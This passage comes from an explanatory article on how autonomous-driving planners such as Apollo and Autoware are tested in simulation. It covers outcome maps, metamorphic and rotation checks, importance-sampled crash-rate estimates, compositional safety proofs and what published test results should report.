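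None of the eight autopilots is determinate when accelerating. In one yield-sign crossing, Carla's autopilot started at 5.0 m/s, 11.05 m before the critical zone, with the arriving vehicle 27.6 m away, and crossed safely. During that run, after the car had travelled 2.7 m, its speed was 6.3 m/s and the arriving vehicle was 20.75 m away. When Li and colleagues started a new run from exactly that state, the car accelerated less and collided with the arriving vehicle inside the zone.

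Much of this depends on what counts as the car's state. In the braking comparison, two cars count as identical if they have the same position and speed, even though one is already braking hard and the other isn't. If the tester also restored the braking rate, Apollo's limits would allow both cars to stop in the same distance.

On a real road, a car can meet an obstacle while cruising at 15 m/s or while slowing from 20 m/s, and a test of the second case does not cover the first. A tester has to treat acceleration as another parameter or choose the harder starting conditions, which are those without any braking.

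### Checks that need no critical values

A tester can look for violations of rationality and determinacy by comparing one run with another, without calculating when a car should go. Rotating the whole scene gives an even simpler comparison. If every road at a junction has the same signs and shape, a quarter turn should not change how the car drives.

*Simulation-based Validation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Wang et al., 2023) tests whether one result can stand in for others, using LGSVL's built-in autopilot. One car started at each entrance of a four-way junction with stop signs, and each could take any of three exits, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. Many of these are rotated versions of each other, and grouping them leaves 24 distinct cases. If rotation makes no difference to the result, 24 tests can replace 81.

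In one group, three cars turned the same way and the fourth turned the other way. All four started from rest, 20 m from the junction. In three of the four rotated versions, two cars were in the junction at once, breaking the rule that allows only one. In the remaining version, the cars went through one at a time. A tester who ran only that version would have concluded that the autopilot obeys the rule.

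Li and Wang traced the difference to a central scheduler in the simulator that decides which car goes next. It uses a hidden zone that is smaller than the junction and off-centre. When a car leaves this zone, the scheduler sends in the next one, even if the first is still in the junction. In the version that passed, the zone happened to be close to the exits the cars were using, so each car had left the junction before the next entered. In the July 2025 classification, LGSVL's autopilot is one of the three without irrational failures, so the rotation check found a kind of inconsistency that varying x_a and x_f cannot reveal.

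Another check is to add a vehicle that should not change the planner's decision. Li and colleagues tested LMDrive this way at the entrance to a merge. With one arriving vehicle 35 m away, LMDrive merged ahead of it. When they added a second vehicle 45 m away, behind the first, LMDrive waited until both had passed.

The two tests are not quite equivalent, although Li and colleagues treat them as if exactly the same ways of driving were safe in both. With one arriving vehicle, LMDrive could also have merged as soon as that vehicle had passed, but a second vehicle blocks this option. Going first remains possible in both tests, provided the second vehicle keeps a safe distance from the first, so the change of decision is still suspicious. If anything, LMDrive has more reason to go first when two vehicles are coming, because waiting takes longer. But 35 m is close to the range where LMDrive switches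 from waiting to going, and Li and colleagues don't say how many times they repeated the tests, so normal variation may explain the result.

Checks like these are a form of metamorphic testing, which tests whether related inputs produce suitably related outputs. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, 2022) applies it to drones avoiding obstacles and describes it as useful where the right outcome of a test is hard to determine.

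The search for such pairs can be automated. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (2024) describes a method that starts from one scenario and applies a sequence of changes, such as adding, deleting or replacing an object. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) uses 11 relations in Carla. One requires a car avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way when other road users are added to the scene.

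That relation is too broad to prove a defect by itself. If a new cyclist is exactly where the car was about to swerve, the steering should change. Li and colleagues choose the extra vehicle's position more carefully, but even their example turned out not to be fully equivalent.

Comparison alone also misses any fault that affects both runs equally. When the four cars at the junction started 0.3 m from their stop signs, every rotated version that Li and Wang list broke the one-car rule. Because the versions agreed, only the check against the traffic rules revealed the problem. Unlike a test for equivalence, rationality also predicts the outcome when one test is easier than the other.

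### A shorter test procedure

If an autopilot is rational and determinate, Li and colleagues propose to replace the full set of maps with a much smaller number of tests:

1. Test only the hardest behaviour of the other two vehicles, so that only x_e, v_e, x_a and x_f vary.
2. For each choice of x_e and v_e, test only around the critical values of x_a and x_f. Rationality covers the easier cases.
3. Start the ego vehicle only from the greatest distance at which the autopilot begins the manoeuvre. Determinacy covers the states the car passes through afterwards.
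4. Divide the range of starting speeds into intervals and test only at their ends.

For speeds within an interval, the last step of the procedure uses the critical x_a from the slower end and the critical x_f from the faster end, because neither end is harder in every respect. A faster car reaches the merging point sooner, which lowers the critical x_a, but it then needs more room to stop, which raises the critical x_f.

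Apollo's braking and acceleration limits give these values for a merge that always begins 31.7 m from the merging point:

| Ego speed | Time to merging point | Critical x_a | Critical x_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 2.7 s | 119.3 m | 28.2 m |
| 12.5 m/s | 2.3 s | 110.2 m | 33.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 2.0 s | 103.3 m | 40.1 m |

A safe way through exists at every speed between 10 and 15 m/s if x_a is at least 119.3 m and x_f is at least 40.1 m. At 12.5 m/s, smaller distances would also be enough, so the procedure misses a strip of cases where safe progress is possible. Adding 12.5 m/s as a test speed narrows this strip. Li and colleagues measure coverage as the area the procedure covers divided by the total area where safe progress is possible.

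The argument for this step has a gap, because the calculation shows that a safe way of driving exists at 12.5 m/s but not that the autopilot will choose it. Their definition of rationality compares different values of x_a and x_f at one speed, so it does not cover what happens between two speeds. Apollo's merges show why this matters. Apollo crashes from rest, has no crashes at 5 or 10 m/s, and waits over an unexpected range at 15 m/s. Li and colleagues had themselves noted in 2024 that some problems disappear as the speed rises while others emerge.

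More basically, testers don't know whether an autopilot is rational before they test it. InterFuser had irrational safety failures in 1.7% of its merge tests. If 1.7% of starting conditions fail this way, a tester who picks conditions at random needs 175 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one such failure, which is more runs than there are cells in InterFuser's map for merging from rest. Even if none of those runs failed this way, rarer failures could remain, so testing alone can't justify the shortcut.

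### The case for building testable autopilots

Li and colleagues therefore want developers to design rationality and determinacy into an autopilot from the start. For determinacy, they recommend a planner that calculates the next state only from the current state and the surroundings. They think conventional design can achieve rationality, at least in theory, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee it for an end-to-end network. In 2024, they had argued for limiting AI to perception and leaving decisions to conventional software.

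A simple planner can meet the requirement by pulling out whenever x_a and x_f both exceed fixed thresholds for its current speed and distance, because it will then never wait in an easier case than one where it would go. Going will also be safe if the thresholds are high enough and the car carries out the manoeuvre as calculated. A similar constraint could be built into a network that receives the distances as numbers, but a network that receives camera images has no input that simply gets larger as the arriving vehicle gets further away.

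A sensible planner may still have good reasons to break the rule for going. The argument for the rule is that the ego vehicle can always repeat, in an easier case, the drive that worked in a harder one. That is true if the other vehicles leave it at least as much time and room at every moment, but an outcome map fixes only where they start. If another driver reacts, the case that looked easier can turn out to be harder. In Apollo's merges at 15 m/s, a nearby arriving vehicle let the ego vehicle in but a more distant one did not. A careful human driver would also go when a nearby car yields and wait when a more distant one keeps coming. Almost all of Apollo's 12.7% irrational overcaution comes from these merges, so it is weak evidence against the planner.

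Limited perception can be another good reason. A car may be able to measure the speed of a vehicle 110 m away but not one 150 m away. If the more distant vehicle might be travelling far above the speed limit, waiting for it is reasonable. This reason has a limit too, since beyond some distance even a speeding car would arrive too late to matter. It also doesn't apply to Apollo and Autoware in these tests, because the simulator gave them exact positions and speeds.

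Neither reason excuses a crash, because the ego vehicle could have stopped safely before the critical zone in all these tests, even when the planner was unsure what the other driver would do. It makes sense to apply one part of rationality more strictly than the other. An autopilot that passes a harder case should never fail an easier one, but waiting in the easier case should prompt a closer look. Testers can remove the most common excuse by having the arriving vehicle drive at a constant speed, and then study reactions to other drivers separately.

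Determinacy can also conflict with good driving, because a planner drives better with memory. A planner that has detected a motorcycle disappearing behind a parked lorry should still allow for it a second later. If a tester restarts the car at that point, the planner has no memory of the motorcycle and the car may pull out. The restart causes this error by erasing part of the planner's state. Developers could solve this by letting testers save and restore the planner's memory, but testers would then have many more possible states to test.

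Even with these exceptions, both properties would reduce the testing needed and make defects easier to locate, but they would not make an autopilot safe. LGSVL's autopilot is one of the three that count as rational in the July 2025 results and the only one of the eight with determinate braking, yet it crashed in 31.5% of its merge tests and failed all 53 of its tests at traffic lights.

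## How much a map proves about safety on the road

Li and colleagues ran many of their tests close to the boundary between waiting and going, so the 31.5% crash share of LGSVL's autopilot does not mean that the autopilot would crash in nearly a third of its merges on a real road.

### Why a share of cells is not a crash rate

In Apollo's map for merging from rest, 8 of the 228 cells (3.5%) contain crashes. If each cell stands for the starting conditions nearest to it, these eight cover a strip 5 m deep and about 232 m long, or about 1.1% of the 320 m by 320 m square. The share of the area is smaller than the share of cells because the grid is finer near the boundary, where the crashes are.

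Refinement also distorts comparisons between autopilots. Apollo's lane-change maps are irregular, so the testers kept adding cells until they had run 2,688 tests. Autoware waited everywhere, which left nothing to refine, so its maps took only 381 tests. About 33% of Apollo's tests ended in a defect, while Autoware had no unsafe runs. The average of the two shares is 17%, but pooling the tests gives 29% because Apollo has seven times as many tests.

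The share of the area is a fairer measure, but it still weights every distance equally, however common it is. To estimate a crash rate, a tester has to multiply the chance of a crash in each cell by how often traffic produces that starting condition, and add up the results.

Suppose Apollo is stopped at the yield sign and the road beyond is clear for at least 90 m. Vehicles on the main road travel at 80 km/h and arrive independently of each other. They are 667 m apart on average on a quiet road with 120 vehicles an hour, and 133 m apart on a busy road with 600. If the average spacing is D, the probability that the next vehicle is more than d metres away is exp(−d/D).

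| Distance of arriving vehicle | Apollo's behaviour | Share of map's x_a range | Share on quiet road | Share on busy road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 87.5 m | Waits | 27.3% | 12.3% | 48.1% |
| 87.5 to 92.5 m | Crashes | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Over 92.5 m | Goes safely | 71.1% | 87.0% | 50.0% |

The car meets the crash band almost three times as often on the busy road as on the quiet one. It also has to wait more often there, and after each wait it has to judge a new gap. Over a complete merge, the chance of pulling out in the crash band is 0.7% on the quiet road and 3.7% on the busy one.

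These numbers illustrate the method and are not estimates for a real car. Real traffic comes in clusters, and human drivers may brake for a car that pulls out. The map also ends at 320 m, so the example assumes Apollo would behave the same way with no front vehicle.

### Importance sampling

Drawing tests at random from realistic traffic would give an unbiased crash rate, but most runs would be uneventful. Importance sampling draws more tests from dangerous conditions and corrects for this afterwards. If P(x) is the probability of a starting condition in traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test, each result gets the weight P(x)/q(x):

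crash rate ≈ (1/n) · Σ cᵢ · P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, and cᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

On the busy road, the crash band has a probability of 1.9%. If the tester draws half of 100 tests from that band, each crash gets a weight of 0.019/0.5 = 0.038. The 50 crashes then give the correct estimate of 50 × 0.038/100, or 1.9%. If the tester drew all 100 tests from ordinary traffic, about two would end in a crash, and the tester would need about 5,000 tests for the same precision.

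The saving is this large only because the tester already knows where the crashes are. If a defect lies in conditions the test rarely samples, most estimates will miss it, and a single crash there can carry an enormous weight. Every condition that occurs in traffic therefore needs a reasonable chance of being selected.

### An assessment that estimates a crash rate

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published results from applying their two-part safety assessment to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware. They gave the software the true positions of other road users, so perception errors did not affect the results.

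The first part tests 14 driving skills in 783 cases, each run three times. For most skills, the team calculated how hard the car would have to brake or accelerate to avoid a crash, and compared this with recorded human driving. They left out cases that need almost no reaction and cases that no car could handle. Cut-in cases, for example, require braking of 0.27 to 7.06 m/s². The autopilot fails a skill if it crashes even once.

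Autoware passed six of the 14. The table shows nine of them.

| Situation | Cases | Runs that ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Autoware turns left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% |
| Autoware turns right into traffic | 37 | 32.4% |
| Autoware enters a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% |
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% |
| An oncoming car drifts into Autoware's lane | 51 | 71.2% |
| An oncoming car turns left across its path | 99 | 55.6% |
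| Another car enters the roundabout ahead of it | 74 | 45.9% |
| A pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% |
| A pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |

The first three situations resemble those on outcome maps, because Autoware has to choose when to go. In the other six, another road user moves into Autoware's path, a kind of situation that outcome maps leave out. Four of these six have the highest crash shares in the table.

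These percentages are not crash rates either, because the team deliberately ran more of the difficult cases. Skills with more cases are also harder to pass. An autopilot that crashes in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of failing a skill with 33 cases and a 95% chance of failing one with 99.

For a skill the autopilot has passed, Liu and colleagues calculate how confident they can be that it would also avoid a crash in untested cases. The calculation assumes that a pass in one test also covers similar cases, over a smaller range when the test is riskier. This assumption can fail, as when Apollo crashed at 90 m but was safe at 85 and 95 m.

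The second part estimates the crash rate in continuous traffic. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, which has roundabouts and intersections with traffic lights. The other vehicles behaved like human drivers and occasionally overlooked a nearby vehicle. The team adjusted these errors until the simulated human traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash data.

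The software then used importance sampling. At each dangerous moment, it selected the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and made that vehicle's risky moves more probable. It recorded the ratio P/q at every time step and multiplied these ratios to get the run's weight.

Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 332 miles. An average human driver has one every 333,000 miles. Part of this gap may reflect minor collisions that people never report, and Autoware had the right of way in some of its crashes, but neither is likely to explain a factor of 1,000. The estimate applies only to one route with a 30 mph speed limit, in daylight and good weather.

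The laps also exposed a fault that a grid could easily miss. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular relative positions. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it.

### From safe junctions to safe routes

A crash rate measured on one route may not apply to another. Li and colleagues rely on the proof in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* to extend results from single junctions to whole routes.

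The proof gives each vehicle a free space, which is the stretch of its route that it may currently use. The free space ends at the vehicle ahead or at a sign where the vehicle still has to wait. It is never longer than the braking distance from the speed limit. The argument then has four steps:

1. At the start, every vehicle can stop within its free space, and no two free spaces overlap.
2. A vehicle may extend its free space across a junction only when it has clearance. In a merge, the arriving vehicle must still be a full braking distance away when the ego vehicle gets there. The arriving vehicle's free space is no longer than that distance, so it ends before the merging point.
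3. Until the next update, each vehicle stays within its own free space, so no vehicles collide.
4. The far end of a free space never moves back towards the vehicle. Every vehicle can therefore still stop in time, and the same argument applies to the next update.

The number of vehicles and the shape of the road network make no difference, because the argument looks only at each vehicle and its neighbours. But Bozga and Sifakis need several assumptions:

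- Visibility: the planner knows the position and speed of everything in view. Where its view of a joining road ends, it assumes that a vehicle is approaching at the speed limit. The view never shrinks from one update to the next.
- Priority: signs, lights and traffic rules determine who may go first at each junction.
- Responsibility: every driver obeys these rules and stays within the free space they allow.
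- Separation: junctions are far enough apart that a driver has to deal with only one at a time.

The planner must also update at least every 200 ms, given a lowest speed limit of 5 km/h and braking at 3.4 m/s².

A planner can pass every cell of a map without meeting the proof's conditions, because a map samples only some starting conditions. The proof also has a stricter rule for crossing at a yield sign. It adds the arriving vehicle's braking distance to the distance that vehicle covers while the ego vehicle crosses, and the tests do not. For Apollo starting from rest, this raises the arriving vehicle's required distance, x_a, from 120.0 m to 179.5 m. A planner that crosses with the arriving vehicle 130 m away can therefore pass the test and still break the proof's rule.

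Small failure rates also add up over a journey. If a car fails at one junction in 1,000, it has about a 2% chance of failing somewhere on a route with 20 junctions. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) calls for failure rates of about 10⁻⁸ per hour in safety-critical tasks, and considers such rates currently impossible with AI components. For a car that passes 30 junctions an hour, that means about one failure in 3 billion junctions.

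Testing alone would need about 9 billion junctions without a failure to establish such a rate with 95% confidence. The 2024 maps of four autopilots contain 14,506 tests. Even if one autopilot had passed that many tests drawn from real traffic, they would show only that it fails at fewer than about one junction in 4,800. The proof could avoid the need for so much testing, but only for an autopilot whose design meets the proof's conditions.

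### Where the assumptions break down

Drivers often exceed the speed limit. In Apollo's merge at 15 m/s, the critical x_a is 103.3 m for an arriving vehicle travelling at 80 km/h. At 100 km/h, the same calculation gives about 142 m. A planner that assumes the arriving vehicle obeys the speed limit and pulls out when it is 110 m away would leave a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h too little room to brake.

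Other drivers do not always give way when they should. On a test track, Liu and colleagues ran Autoware in a real car among simulated vehicles. In one run, the car entered an intersection on green while a simulated vehicle ran a red light from the side. Autoware slowed the car down but still hit the vehicle. Under the responsibility assumption, the other driver is to blame. That is reasonable, but passengers also need a car that can cope with other people's mistakes.

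Pedestrians raise a similar problem because the proof covers only vehicles and traffic signals. Its fourth step rules out sudden drops in free space, but a person who steps into the road causes one. This seems to matter in practice, since Autoware avoided every pedestrian at a crosswalk but hit most of those who crossed elsewhere.

The proof handles hidden vehicles better. Suppose a hedge limits the view of the main road to 70 m. Apollo needs 103.3 m to merge at 15 m/s, so the planner has to assume a vehicle is coming and prepare to stop. Once stopped, it needs only 59.5 m, so it can pull out. If the view is only 50 m, the planner will never pull out, whereas a human driver would edge forward to see more. The view can also shrink suddenly, for example when a lorry passes, which breaks the visibility assumption.

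Sensor errors shift the boundary. If a car overestimates distances by 5%, an arriving vehicle 86 m away seems to be 90 m away, and Apollo would pull out from rest when it should wait. Maps made with exact positions cannot show this effect, and simulated sensors may not reproduce the errors that real rain, glare and dirt cause.

### Open-source autopilots and deployed cars

The 2024 maps cover Apollo 8.0, Autoware.Universe 1.0 and the autopilots of two simulators, and their results cannot be assumed to hold for commercial robotaxis. Liu and colleagues report that by early 2026 Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten US cities and Baidu was operating in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. They also acknowledge that Autoware may perform worse than commercial systems such as Waymo's. Baidu's robotaxis may use different software from the open-source version of Apollo.

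Outside testers can examine commercial cars without access to their software. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of the company's Full Self-Driving software on the Mcity track. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. A positioning device on the Tesla triggered the platforms' movements, but the Tesla relied on its own sensors.

The Tesla passed all ten tests, five with a car turning left and five with a child crossing. This is encouraging, but with only ten tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The tests also covered only two of the 14 skills, at speeds of about 9 m/s.

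The same equipment could be used to check part of an outcome map. A tester could find the boundary in simulation, then run a few cells on either side of it with a real car. If the boundary were different in the track tests, the simulated map would need correcting before anyone used it to judge that car.

### When the other vehicle is also an autopilot

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what tests with scripted traffic can miss. In its example, two cars have the same starting points and destinations in every run. A car driven by an autopilot avoids a collision when the other car follows a script, but the two collide when autopilots drive both, because each reacts to the other.

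Their tool, EVITA, searches for such interactions in three stages:

1. It runs a scenario with several autopilots and records each path they plan.
2. It looks for sudden changes of plan and checks whether another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign is a likely cause. It then sorts these changes by direction and size.
3. A genetic algorithm changes the starting positions, speeds, destinations and traffic lights. It favours scenarios with many different interactions and few vehicles.

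Cavaleri and colleagues tested Apollo on a street in California with two to five vehicles, and the motion planner FrenetiX on five suburban roads and highways with two to eight vehicles. They repeated each experiment ten times. EVITA produced a greater variety of interactions than DoppelTest, which searches directly for crashes and rule violations. Variety makes a dangerous interaction more likely to turn up, but the number of interactions doesn't measure danger, because a change of plan is often just good driving.

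One example of such an interaction is Apollo's merges at 15 m/s, where a nearby arriving vehicle stopped and a more distant one passed. A tester could separate the two causes by making one map with a scripted arriving vehicle and another with an autopilot in that role. Differences between the maps would then come from how the vehicles react to each other. Covering every combination of eight autopilots in the two roles would take 64 maps for each speed and situation.

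Sifakis warns that vehicles that are each safe on their own can still deadlock or become dangerous together. The 2024 proof does not contradict this, because it covers only collisions and traffic violations, and only if all vehicles follow its rules. It does not guarantee that the vehicles keep moving. At an all-way stop, for instance, the vehicle that stopped first is allowed to go first. Bozga and Sifakis have to exclude the case in which two vehicles stop at exactly the same moment, because both would then wait forever.

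### What practitioners think of the method

In the review by Song and colleagues, the car manufacturer's practitioners considered CCTest, the method behind outcome maps, highly valuable and close to their current work. They said differences in performance are clearest near the limits of safety, for example where emergency braking might prevent a crash and another response would not.

They were more sceptical about this kind of research in general. They doubted whether the generated tests represented real driving. Even simple situations involve many parameters. Some of the company's scenarios are recordings that testers cannot freely change, so its systems do not yet support large numbers of variations. They also wanted a common way to compare test methods.

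An outcome map avoids some of this complexity by varying only two distances at a time. A practitioner who doubts the assumptions behind that simplification has good reason to doubt the map.

Before the review, practitioners rated 12 open questions on a scale from 1 to 5. One question that tied for the highest rating, at 4.4, was how to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete. The literature search found 159 different papers on that question, but only one met the inclusion criteria. That paper generates variations of recorded driving situations and does not establish how much coverage is enough.

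This feedback is useful evidence of demand, but it comes from 21 people at one company. They judged presentations of the research and did not try the methods on their own cars. Their approval therefore doesn't show that outcome maps find important defects in commercial systems.

### What a published map should state

Others can judge a map only if they know how the testers produced it. The table lists the information they need.

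| Information | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Autopilot version and any changes to it | Li and colleagues changed how Autoware schedules its modules, so the tested program may behave differently from the original |
| Source of the planner's information | Exact positions from the simulator hide perception errors |
| Speed and control of the other vehicles | An arriving vehicle with its own autopilot may stop and let the ego vehicle in |
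| Ego vehicle's position, speed and acceleration at the start | A car that is already braking can stop in a shorter distance |
| Braking and acceleration functions, length of the critical zone and formulas | Readers can recalculate the critical values and find errors such as a missing braking term |
| Every tested and skipped cell, with the outcome of each run | A single colour per cell hides rare crashes and uneven spacing |
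| Rules for assigning outcomes, including time limits | The same stop can count as waiting, blocking or a traffic violation |
| Situations and road users left out | A map for merging gives no information about pedestrians or drivers who run red lights |

If testers summarise a map as a percentage, they should say whether it is a share of runs, cells or area. To support a claim about crashes in traffic, they also need to report the distribution of starting conditions, the weight of each test and a margin of error. The most useful addition would be a data file with one line per run, so that a city with busy junctions and a rural region with quiet ones could each apply its own traffic figures to the same results.
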